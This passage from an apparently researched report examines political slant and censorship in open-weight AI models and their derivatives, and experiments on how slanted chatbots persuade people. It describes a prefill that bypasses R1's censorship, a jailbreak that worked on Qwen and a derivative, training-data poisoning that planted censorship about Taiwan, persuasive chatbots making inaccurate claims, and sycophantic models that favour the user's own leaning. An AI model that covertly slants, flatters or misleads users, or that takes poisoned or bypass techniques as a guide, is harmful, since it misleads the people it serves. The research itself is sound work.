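The China Media Project found that none of ten companies' models was completely free of Chinese information guidance. That is a demanding standard, because one guided answer is enough to fail it. The ten companies also include the original Chinese developers. The detailed cases are therefore better evidence about inheritance than the total.

Abeja, whose Japanese model kept parts of Beijing's line, is a listed company backed by Google and Nvidia. The government grant for its new models was 100 million yen (about $647,000). Colville and colleagues found that the model it was built on, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, would discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages but followed the Party line on religious freedom and on human rights in Tibet. A developer who tested it only on Tiananmen would probably have thought it safe to build on.

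Much of this remained after Abeja's additional training. When testers asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model eventually answered in Chinese, and in one reply it described itself as "developed by Alibaba Cloud". It briefly stated the official position on religious freedom in China and on China's international reputation. The derivative also kept Qwen's weak safeguards, since a well-known trick for getting chatbots to give dangerous instructions worked on both models.

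Colville and colleagues saw similar patterns in models that companies in California and Germany had built on DeepSeek. A model backed by Singapore's government and trained from Qwen3 reproduced propaganda in some languages but not in others. Colville's team blames the cost of thorough retraining, which few developers want to pay for subjects their customers seldom raise.

### Four Japanese derivatives of Qwen

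Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, measured inheritance more systematically. They took 300 questions from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to help developers comply with Chinese rules. The questions cover overthrowing the state, damaging its security and image, and splitting the country. Ito and Takaguchi asked 25 open-weight models these questions in Chinese and counted replies containing phrases such as "I cannot answer" (a refusal) or "As an AI language model" (a reservation).

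| Models | Replies with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7% |
| 4 Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 11.7% |
| 4 versions of Meta's Llama | 5.8% |

The derivatives' scores varied widely around their average. Two scored 0%, one scored 11%, and the fourth scored 35.7%, which is within the range of the Qwen models in the test. All four had further training on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why it removed the behaviour from some and not others.

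Any cautious model might refuse many of the questions. One asks how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of the set, although Meta had no reason to protect Beijing. The count also misses some propaganda. One derivative replied that Taiwan "is an inseparable part of China" and that the government opposes separatism. That reply, as quoted, contains none of the listed phrases, so it would count as an ordinary answer. The models that scored 0% could have given similar replies, but Ito and Takaguchi also read individual replies and found that two of the derivatives had lost much of the slant.

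The questions were all in Chinese, a language few of these models' Japanese users would use with them. The results show what remained of the base model's politics in the weights, but they may overstate how much of it users in Japan would see.

### DeepSeek's own distilled models

DeepSeek published six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples to reason like R1. Four started from Qwen's weights and two from Llama's. If censorship passed easily from a teacher model to its students, it should have appeared in these models.

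Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested them with 10,030 English prompts on subjects sensitive in China. To leave out subjects that every developer restricts, the researchers discarded prompts that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept only those that R1 censored. An existing set of Chinese-themed prompts had proved unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini also refused about 83% of them.

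R1 censored all of these prompts, which were selected for that reason, but the six distilled models censored only between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. Most of the prompts they still censored concerned the Tiananmen massacre. Ko cites *R1dacted* as evidence that censorship transfers to models distilled from R1, but DeepSeek's own distilled models showed nearly the opposite.

The way R1 censored its answers may explain why so little of the censorship passed to the smaller models. On these prompts, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock reply, usually praising China's position. When Naseh and colleagues began the reasoning for R1 with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary, it gave full answers to 97.86% of the prompts. The smaller models learned from examples of reasoning, so they may have learned how R1 reasons without learning to skip the reasoning on these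 prompts.

The researchers then tried to transfer the censorship on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples, with a few of R1's censored replies about Taiwan mixed in. With 30 such replies, about 3% of the training set, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82% of its answers, or 98.5% if all ten replies used the same refusal. The model still scored about as well in mathematics and science, so ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the problem. But it also began to censor other subjects that are sensitive in China and to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

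A company that collects a Chinese model's answers on history or politics could therefore accidentally pass on the censorship if it doesn't screen the answers.

### CTGT's American student of a Chinese teacher

In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT reported that a Chinese teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had passed on no censorship to student models trained on financial reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest drop in InfoOps Bench. One student started from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posted the results in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*.

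CTGT wrote 152 matched pairs of prompts, each with a Chinese subject and a similar subject from elsewhere. One pair compared the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that ended in famine, with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human ratings. On the main political pairs, the teacher's scores for Chinese subjects differed from those for their counterparts by about 45 points. Every student's gap was within one point of its own base model's.

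Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the DeepSeek model's answer to a question about Uyghur detention camps was that there was no evidence they existed, while the student model's answer was that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

The headline on that article is misleading because CTGT did not undo any censorship. The student's weights came from OpenAI and had never been through DeepSeek's training. The finance examples contained nothing about sensitive Chinese subjects. Several readers of cgorlla's post thought this made the result obvious, and one compared it to looking for censorship in data about forestry. Another quoted CTGT's write-up as listing fewer than 200 training examples of each kind, which is little material for transferring anything.

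The experiment still tested a real possibility, because earlier research on "subliminal learning" had shown that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait, such as a liking for owls, from unrelated training data such as lists of numbers. That happened when teacher and student belonged to the same model family, but DeepSeek and GPT-OSS belong to different ones. CTGT's result fits this pattern, and the company plans to try a Chinese teacher with a student built on Qwen.

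CTGT has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells distilled models to banks and other regulated firms, and Gorlla told Albergotti that such customers were "stuck in paralysis" over Chinese models. CTGT does not currently use Chinese models in the ones it sells, but a reassuring result could widen its market. It has published its prompts and scoring code, so others can check the work. The study's greater weakness is that it covers only one teacher model and one family of student models.

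### Starting weights, training data and framing

These results conflict much less once the details of the training are set side by side.

| Derivative | Starting weights | Sensitive Chinese subjects in the new training | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abeja's model | Qwen | Probably few | Framing, judged by readers | Official line on several subjects |
| Four Japanese derivatives | Qwen | Unknown | Refusal phrases | 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7% |
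| DeepSeek's distilled models | Qwen or Llama | Probably very few censored answers | Refusals and stock replies | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Qwen trained on 30 censored answers | Qwen | Taiwan, on purpose | Refusals and stock replies | 95.5% on Taiwan |
| CTGT's finance students | GPT-OSS | None | Overall treatment, scored by AI judges | Within one point of the base |

The starting weights probably matter most. Abeja started with a model that already had the slant and CTGT with one that didn't, and each derivative stayed close to its base on subjects that the new training left out. DeepSeek's two Llama students also fit this pattern. A Llama model was one of the three that screened the prompts, so their base probably answered nearly all of them from the start.

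A model built on Chinese weights doesn't always keep their political slant. Two of the Japanese derivatives lost most of it. Some Chinese models also have little slant to pass on. Colville and colleagues found almost no information guidance in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but R1-0528, from the same company, had among the highest levels.

Retraining can override a base model's politics on the subjects it covers. Training on thirty censored answers was enough to stop Qwen from answering questions about Taiwan, and training on 40,000 prompts got R1 1776, Perplexity's version of R1, to answer questions that R1 had refused. But retraining sometimes suppresses the old answers without removing them. A misspelling brought back NurAI's original position on Taiwan, and compression brought back some of R1's refusals in R1 1776.

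Part of the remaining disagreement comes from whether a study counts refusals or examines framing. *R1dacted* would classify an answer that discusses Xinjiang at length but leaves out the detention camps as uncensored, while the China Media Project would call it guided. DeepSeek's Qwen-based students could therefore have near-perfect scores and still lean towards Beijing in what they mention. CTGT's judges looked for whitewashing as well as refusals, so its finding is stronger than a refusal count would be.

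Researchers could separate these causes with a fairly small experiment. They would train student models from Qwen and from GPT-OSS on the same DeepSeek answers, once on finance alone and once with modern history included. They would then score all four students and both base models for refusals and framing in English and Chinese. Until then, the best estimate is that a derivative keeps its base model's politics on subjects the derivative's makers never thought about. For example, if a Spanish green party and a Nigerian church both built models on Qwen, the two models might give the same account of Xinjiang even if the groups disagreed about nearly everything in their manifestos.

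### Disclosing the base model

People can judge how varied their assistants are only if they know which ones share a base model, but the loose licences that Colville and colleagues describe let a company use a Chinese base model without disclosing it. Licensing also affects which base a company picks. Ito and Takaguchi attribute Qwen's popularity in Japan partly to its good Japanese and partly to a licence that allows commercial use, whereas Meta's licence for Llama restricts how widely a product can be used.

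Even when a company names its base model, that information can get lost. Ito and Takaguchi list 19 Japanese derivatives, all with a known Chinese base, yet some appear as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency. Someone choosing between a "domestic" Japanese model and Qwen might think they were choosing between different worldviews.

Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about which models they build on. In March 2026, according to Albergotti, critics attacked the American coding-tool company Cursor for basing its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. A coding assistant's answers about Taiwan hardly matter to most of its users, so a company whose chatbot answers political questions could expect harsher criticism.

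As Colville and colleagues read it, the EU's AI Act does little to counter this. The Act puts heavier duties on "providers", who develop a model, than on "deployers", who offer someone else's model to the public. A deployer that substantially retrains a model or puts its own name on it takes on a provider's duties. But Colville and colleagues describe a way around this rule. A developer outside the EU could build on DeepSeek, rename the result and upload it to Hugging Face. A European company that offered this model to the public unchanged would count only as a deployer, and nobody would have to mention DeepSeek, even if the model were used in a field that the Act treats as high-risk.

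The same rule discourages companies from correcting a model's political slant. A European company that found its chatbot repeating the Chinese government's positions would face more paperwork if it retrained the model to remove them than if it left the model unchanged.

Colville and colleagues want the EU to require companies to prominently disclose any outside model they have built on. They write that the Act currently focuses mainly on making sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and much less on which one. They expect the change to cost developers nothing. The criticism of Cursor suggests that some would lose customers, though that is a weak reason to keep users uninformed.

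Such a rule would need to define what counts as building on a model. CTGT's student contains no Chinese weights, but it learned from a Chinese teacher model. On present evidence, users would learn the most from knowing the starting weights, and a "built on Qwen" label would have been a useful warning about Abeja's model. The teacher matters when its answers cover politics or history, so a maker that trained on such answers should name the teacher too.

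## How many people use retuned models

It is hard to count the people who use retuned models because a downloaded copy runs on its owner's computer and sends no data back to the developer. The available evidence is indirect, but it suggests that models with a declared political side are a tiny share of the huge number of altered models in circulation, most of which are not political.

### What a download count includes

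Most published figures come from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that the site counts any request for a model's files as a download. A developer's test program that fetches the same small model every night therefore adds about 30 downloads a month, even if nobody reads what the model writes. AI agents add to this automated traffic. Hugging Face has logged tens of millions of requests from coding agents, though these include searches and uploads as well as downloads.

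Downloads can also understate use. A company that copies a model to its own servers may count as one download, however many customers it serves, and the figures leave out downloads from other sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. A model downloaded fifty thousand times could have a few hundred hobbyists using it or, if a popular app runs on it, millions of users.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of download records for 851,000 models, treats downloads as the closest available proxy for adoption. Download counts work reasonably well for comparing Qwen with Llama, which differ by hundreds of millions of downloads. They are less reliable for a small derivative, because one user's faulty script could double its total for the month.

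### Derivatives, hosted traffic, visits and surveys

The number of derivatives shows which base models developers choose, but many derivatives have almost no users. Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of the models on its site had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Definitions of a derivative also differ. Lambert and Brand leave out copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer and anything with five or fewer downloads. A looser count can include thousands of compressed copies whose politics nobody has tried to change.

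Traffic through hosting services reflects real use more closely than downloads do. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, records how many tokens each one processes. Lambert and Brand found that token counts and downloads showed broadly the same rise in Chinese models, but Qwen led in downloads while DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model tokens in January 2026, at 31.1%. Their OpenRouter data cover only the ten busiest open models each month, so a small political model would not appear. Token counts also don't show how many people use a model, since one busy coding tool can use more tokens than thousands of people chatting about politics.

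Visit counts for an app or website include people who came for something other than the retuned model. A person may open Gab only to read posts, or may have Enoch on a new phone and never open it.

Colville and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 292 European AI users, including companies and developers, in which 87% were willing to use Chinese models. They present this as evidence of attitudes, and it doesn't show how many respondents had used one.

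Surveys are also poor at measuring very small audiences. If one adult in a thousand uses Arya, a survey of 1,000 adults would include about one user. If 1% of the others ticked the wrong box, the survey would also count about ten non-users as users.

### How large the ecosystem is

In the first half of 2025, Qwen was the base of 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face, according to Colville and colleagues. By Lambert and Brand's count, its share of new derivatives reached 69% in February 2026. The share built on Meta's models had fallen to 11%, from a peak of 44% in August 2024.

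*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, put the number of Qwen derivatives at over 100,000 in March. By August it was 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. At that pace, the total would reach about 172,000 to 175,000 by early December.

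Alibaba's own figures are much higher. The company claims more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compares that claim with Hugging Face's count. It also compares download figures: Alibaba claims 3 billion, while Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion for the year to August. Alibaba may be counting a longer period and other websites, including its own. Qwen is far ahead on either set of figures, since Google's models had 418 million downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million.

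Most of these 150,000 Qwen derivatives have nothing to do with politics. But they tend to keep Qwen's slant on subjects their makers never considered, so they are likely to offer less political variety than one would expect from so many models.

### Downloads of the political models

The counts for individual political models are small, except for R1 1776. For comparison, the table also includes one popular model with its refusals removed.

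| Model | Downloads | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | 57,030 in one month, about 73,000 in another | Hugging Face, 2025 |
| R1 1776 | About 132,800 in total | Ollama, early 2026 |
| Enoch | 734 in one month, 412 in another | Hugging Face, spring 2026 |
| Satoshi 7B | 32 in a month | Hugging Face, 2025 |
| Satoshi 7B, a user's copy | 52 in total | Ollama, undated |
| An uncensored Qwen3.6-27B | 552,026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |

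Hugging Face listed 73,000 downloads in one month for Perplexity's R1 1776, which has 671 billion parameters. Most of those downloads can't have come from people running the full model at home, because at two bytes per parameter it takes up about 1.3 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many were probably automated or partial. The same listing showed only 1,830 downloads for the smaller 70-billion-parameter version, which more people could run.

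Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, distributes that smaller version, and its total for Perplexity's R1 1776 is probably better evidence of interest from individuals. Qwen had 87.5 million downloads in December 2025, about 1,200 times the highest monthly figure for R1 1776. Interest in R1 1776 may also have faded. In November 2026 OpenRouter still listed the model but gave no price for it, which suggests that developers can no longer buy access there.

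The figures for Enoch come from a 12-billion-parameter model published on Hugging Face by Mike Adams's non-profit, the Consumer Wellness Center (CWC). Its documentation doesn't mention the name "Enoch", but the size, developer and subject all match. If this is Enoch, Adams built it on Mistral Nemo 12B, which CWC credits as the base model. The model had 734 downloads in one month, and a later Hugging Face listing showed 412 monthly downloads and 30 "likes". These numbers are low for a project that, according to Brighteon, took about $2 million and two years of Adams's time. But people can also use the model on a website or download it there, so the Hugging Face figures cover only part of its audience.

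Satoshi 7B had hardly any users left by 2025. Hugging Face showed 32 downloads in a month, and its Ollama listing showed 52 in total. Spirit of Satoshi now requires a contact form, which probably reduces both casual and automated downloads.

It is unclear how many people use DeepSeek-R1-Safe, and a download count would be an especially poor measure. The model needs at least eight of Huawei's AI servers, so its users are probably Chinese companies and public bodies. One of them could use a single copy to run a service for millions of customers, who might not know which model they were using.

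### Models with refusals removed

People download general-purpose "uncensored" models far more often than partisan ones. Many makers of these models use abliteration, which edits a model directly to suppress refusals. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, counts more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. A free tool called Heretic can now make one in a few minutes. Enterprise DNA's *An "uncensored" 27B open-weight model claiming near-frontier reasoning at 4-bit quantization* reports that one model made with Heretic had passed half a million downloads by July 2026.

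Other counts are based on different definitions of the category. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) studied 8,608 repositories of models with altered safety training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models, 25 of them with more than a million downloads each. But the most downloaded model on its list, with over 19 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original release from Mistral that many people used as an ordinary base model. Its downloads are therefore weak evidence of demand for a chatbot without refusals.

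Nobody has measured what share of this use is political, but it is probably small. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found many models producing erotic role-play, along with hateful and violent text and malicious code, though the study was looking for criminal abuse and so would tend to find it. NPR's examples include pornography, advice on scam calls and a terrorist sympathiser's research into explosives, but also legitimate security work. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included election disinformation among its test requests. The original models complied with unsafe requests 19.2% of the time, and the altered models did so much more often. This shows what the altered models could do for a propagandist, but not how often people make such requests.

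Removing a model's refusals makes it more willing to write propaganda for any side but may hardly change its own opinions, so an uncensored model need not favour a party. Testers found that "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek still gave the Chinese government's account of Taiwan, and a person who downloads an uncensored Qwen for role-play may get the same account.

Some people who make these models have a political motive. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, Heretic's developer, told NPR that a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable" creates a stifling intellectual climate. LeCun has a similar worry, but Weidmann's remedy is a tool that answers everything rather than a choice of assistants with different values. Half a million downloads of an uncensored model are therefore weak evidence of demand for partisan models.

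### Partisan chatbots beside ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

Most people who use a partisan chatbot probably do so through a website or a social network, which download counts don't measure. It is unclear how many people use Arya, Enoch's website or Truth Social's search assistant. Gab's or Truth Social's membership would give an upper limit at best, since many members may never try the chatbot.

The mainstream assistants have far more users. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Google said the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users. Even if a million people used Arya every week, ChatGPT would have had 800 times as many users. Grok is harder to compare because it is built into X, so a count of everyone with access would include many people who never use it.

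The makers of partisan models have also tried to reach people who would not visit their websites. Phones and laptops sold with Enoch installed may appeal to customers who distrust online services, but each device adds at most a user or two.

Arya's public replies on X could reach more people, because thousands can read an answer that one user asked for, even if they have never heard of Gab. Influencers who post screenshots of Uncensored AI's answers also spread them beyond its users. In both cases, far more people could see the chatbot's answers than use it, so counting its users would miss most of its audience.

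### Covert use by a Russian influence network

Readers of a covert propaganda site don't know that a retuned model wrote what they are reading. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, describes a Russian-linked network that set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. The sites posed as local news outlets, political parties and fact-checkers in several countries. Recorded Future believes that John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence.

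The company also found evidence that CopyCop had begun running its own uncensored derivatives of Meta's Llama 3 instead of relying on Western AI services. This means no provider can see the network's requests or close its account. The evidence includes code that Dougan showed on French television and fragments of AI-written text left in published articles. It is less certain exactly which models the network uses, because identifying them depended partly on which uncensored versions are most popular.

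Removing refusals did not give Dougan a model with the politics he wanted. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and called for models trained from a Russian perspective. He had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune on, but it is unclear whether he ever did the fine-tuning. CopyCop's known use of AI is therefore mostly to rewrite articles from real news outlets, some with a pro-Russian slant. Recorded Future thinks the uncensored models may have made the network clumsier, because removing refusals can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions.

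CopyCop's 300 websites do not have a large readership. Of 35 aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had only republished existing news. Recorded Future nevertheless considers CopyCop's impact significant, because sympathetic influencers spread its targeted stories and often get a strong response. People probably prepared many of those stories, and the AI text mainly made the websites look like working newsrooms. It is hard to tell how much of CopyCop's reach depends on its models.

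### Is there a market for partisan assistants?

Politically retuned models are on sale, but there is little sign so far that large numbers of people choose an assistant for its politics. Spirit of Satoshi ran out of money, and Adams gives his model away. Truth Social offered its assistant to people who were already using the site. The widest exposure to politically shaped derivatives may come through products that people chose for other reasons, such as a Japanese business tool built on Qwen. That audience can't be counted because companies don't have to name their base models.

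Low use could mean that people dislike partisan assistants, but it could equally mean that people use the best system around, as LeCun said they would. Someone who wants a conservative chatbot has had to choose between Arya, which garbles some of its answers, and much more capable products from OpenAI or Google. A fairer test would be to offer people a partisan assistant as good as ChatGPT at tax forms and homework.

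For now, small audiences limit both the benefits that supporters hope for and the harms that critics fear. A chatbot with a few thousand users can't give a country the diversity of a free press or divide it into groups that disagree about basic facts. It could still matter a great deal within a small community, particularly if a church or school made it the standard source of advice. A handful of users can also put a chatbot's answers in front of many readers, as happens on X.

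The number of users could also change quickly. Retuning is cheap, and a social network or government with millions of existing users could switch them to a retuned assistant without persuading anyone to download it. The assistant could gain a mass audience within days, and its users would not have chosen its politics.

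## What politically slanted assistants do to the people who use them

If a social network switched its members to a retuned assistant, many would be talking to a chatbot that disagreed with them politically. In experiments, one short conversation with such a chatbot has often shifted people's political views, at least for a while. Most researchers slanted their chatbots with a system prompt instead of retuning the weights, but participants saw only the answers, so the results probably apply to retuned models too.

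### Chatbots that campaign for a candidate

Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes to a chatbot randomly assigned to promote either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

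The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people). The chatbots moved opposing voters there by about 10 points. Americans already had firmer opinions of Trump and Harris, which may explain the difference.

Chatbots that supported a participant's own candidate had little effect, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Committed supporters may have had little room to move up the scale.

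Some people also changed their voting intentions. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, switched to the chatbot's candidate. About a third of the American effect remained a month later, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

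### Persuasion through sheer quantity of facts

*Science* published a much larger experiment at the same time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, people moved an average of 9.4 points out of 100 towards the model's position, and those who had disagreed with it at first moved an average of 15.2 points. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

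The most effective of eight instructions was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted their opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model about the user's opinions and background added less than half a point on average. Similarly, in one trial from the Rand and Pennycook experiments, a chatbot lost about half its persuasive effect when the researchers told it not to use facts.

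The models were less accurate when they made more factual claims. With the fact-heavy instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. Rand suspects that a model pressed to keep giving facts eventually runs out of true ones. In the *Nature* experiments, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

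The persuasion does not seem to have depended on false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. They estimated that their most persuasive combination of methods would make 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, and shift people's views by 15.9 points. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. If that link is causal, dropping the six or seven inaccurate claims would reduce the effect by only about two points. A party could therefore have an assistant that is both honest and persuasive.

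Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a person most, and used it to choose each of Llama's replies. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. But the predictor needed 56,283 conversations with real people, which few organizations could collect. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations, which is much closer to what makers of partisan models do, produced no significant gain.

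### A hidden slant

The people in these experiments knew they were talking to an AI that would argue for a position. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) hid the AI's slant. They gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a version of GPT-3.5 secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants exchanged an average of five messages with it on each task.

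In one task, people played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with a model and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative model took 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who used the liberal model took 6.6% away from public safety and gave 5.0% more to education.

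In the other task, people asked the model about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The slanted models usually moved opinion in the intended direction, even among members of the opposing party. In most of the exceptions, people already agreed with the model or the neutral version had moved them just as far.

The liberal and conservative models used much the same persuasive techniques in the budget task but emphasised different things. The conservative model wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about fairness and vulnerable residents. This difference in emphasis is close to information guidance.

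Fisher and colleagues measured only the immediate effect, and their models had firm instructions to take a side. A model that merely leans one way may have much less influence. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested this on 1,523 Americans, who discussed gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with models for three minutes each. For each issue, the researchers used the most liberal and the most conservative of the models they had measured. They sometimes told the model to argue its side, and sometimes only to stay on topic.

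Models told to argue a side moved people's positions 10.6 percentage points more than models that were not. Without that instruction, a model's own lean had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the sample was large enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would be meaningful. This supports the idea that a deliberate slant does more harm than an unintended one. But an effect too small to detect in a three-minute conversation could still add up over hundreds of them.

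Aldahoul and colleagues also found that people moved less when a model argued against their own party, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found larger shifts among people who disagreed. Their different methods could explain this. Hackenburg's participants answered on a 100-point scale, where someone who disagrees has further to move. Aldahoul's chose only "support" or "oppose" and were classed as opponents by their party, not by their view of the proposal. The Aldahoul result also contradicted the team's own pilot study, so it needs to be replicated. Under either result, disagreeing with a chatbot does not reliably protect people from being persuaded by it.

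### Whether it helps to know about the slant

The case for openly slanted models depends on users making allowances for a slant they know about. According to Nature Asia, participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many changed their views anyway. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people who used a slanted model noticed the slant, and it influenced them about as much as those who didn't notice. That comparison is weak because the groups were small and the people who noticed may have received more blatantly slanted answers.

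Labeling a text as AI-generated makes little difference to how persuasive it is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points, with no significant change when a label named AI as the author. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the same for conversations. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one, even though 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it.

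People who see a label of this kind learn that a machine is writing but not what its makers want. The transparency study found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade did reduce its effect. Declaring a party loyalty is closer to this than to an AI label, so it would probably help too. But the *Nature* results suggest that much of the effect would remain. Real users seem to discount only part of the slant, unlike the careful newspaper reader in economic theory, who discounts all of it.

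None of these experiments gave people identical slanted answers with and without a party's name attached, which would be the most direct test of whether declaring a loyalty matters. Experience with AI may or may not help people resist the slant. In Fisher and colleagues' study, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were swayed less on conservative topics. Aldahoul and colleagues had five times as many participants and found no reliable effect of familiarity with language models.

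### Choosing a left-wing or right-wing fact-checker

A market of partisan assistants would let people avoid their opponents' chatbots altogether, and many probably would. In He, Horne and Nevo's *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 705 Americans used chatbots based on GPT-5.1 to check political headlines, half of which were false. A left-leaning version searched outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and a right-leaning one searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. In the first study, 412 people used both versions, and in the second, 293 saw the lists of outlets and chose one version.

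Among participants who could choose, 88.8% of liberals and three-quarters of moderates took the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives took the right-leaning one. There was no neutral option, so the study can't show whether people would prefer a partisan chatbot to an even-handed one. He and colleagues cite preliminary research on X which found that Republicans tended to ask Grok for fact-checks instead of the more neutral Perplexity. Those users were making a real-world choice, although Grok also has the advantage of being X's own chatbot.

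People's politics affected which chatbot they chose much more than whether they believed it. The table shows how much their trust in a headline changed, on a five-point scale, after they talked to a chatbot about it.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | People who used both | People who chose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
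| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot correctly called a headline false, it made no difference whether people thought its politics were close to their own. But when a true headline was unwelcome to someone's side, a chatbot they saw as politically distant raised their trust in the headline slightly less than one they saw as moderate.

People will accept a correction from the other side's chatbot, which is encouraging. The bottom half of the table is more worrying, because people also believed the chatbots' mistakes. There were fairly few of these, since He and colleagues told the chatbots to consult professional fact-checkers where possible. Even so, the right-leaning version recognised only 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. Arya's instructions included outright falsehoods. If its users respond as these participants did, many will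 believe it, and so will some people who don't share its politics.

### Whether people want a chatbot that agrees with them

Several experiments have studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. People's reactions to a sycophantic assistant give some idea of how they would respond to one slanted toward their own politics, although sycophancy itself doesn't favor any party.

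*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models in three experiments with 2,405 participants, but these experiments dealt with personal conflicts, not politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), used four political topics and 3,285 people. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed these chatbots because they felt validated, and Rathje's team warned of AI "echo chambers".

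Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, are less worried. They point out that ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes in the Rathje study, while models explicitly told to flatter or challenge people sometimes did. In their own experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing, giving to strangers and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning.

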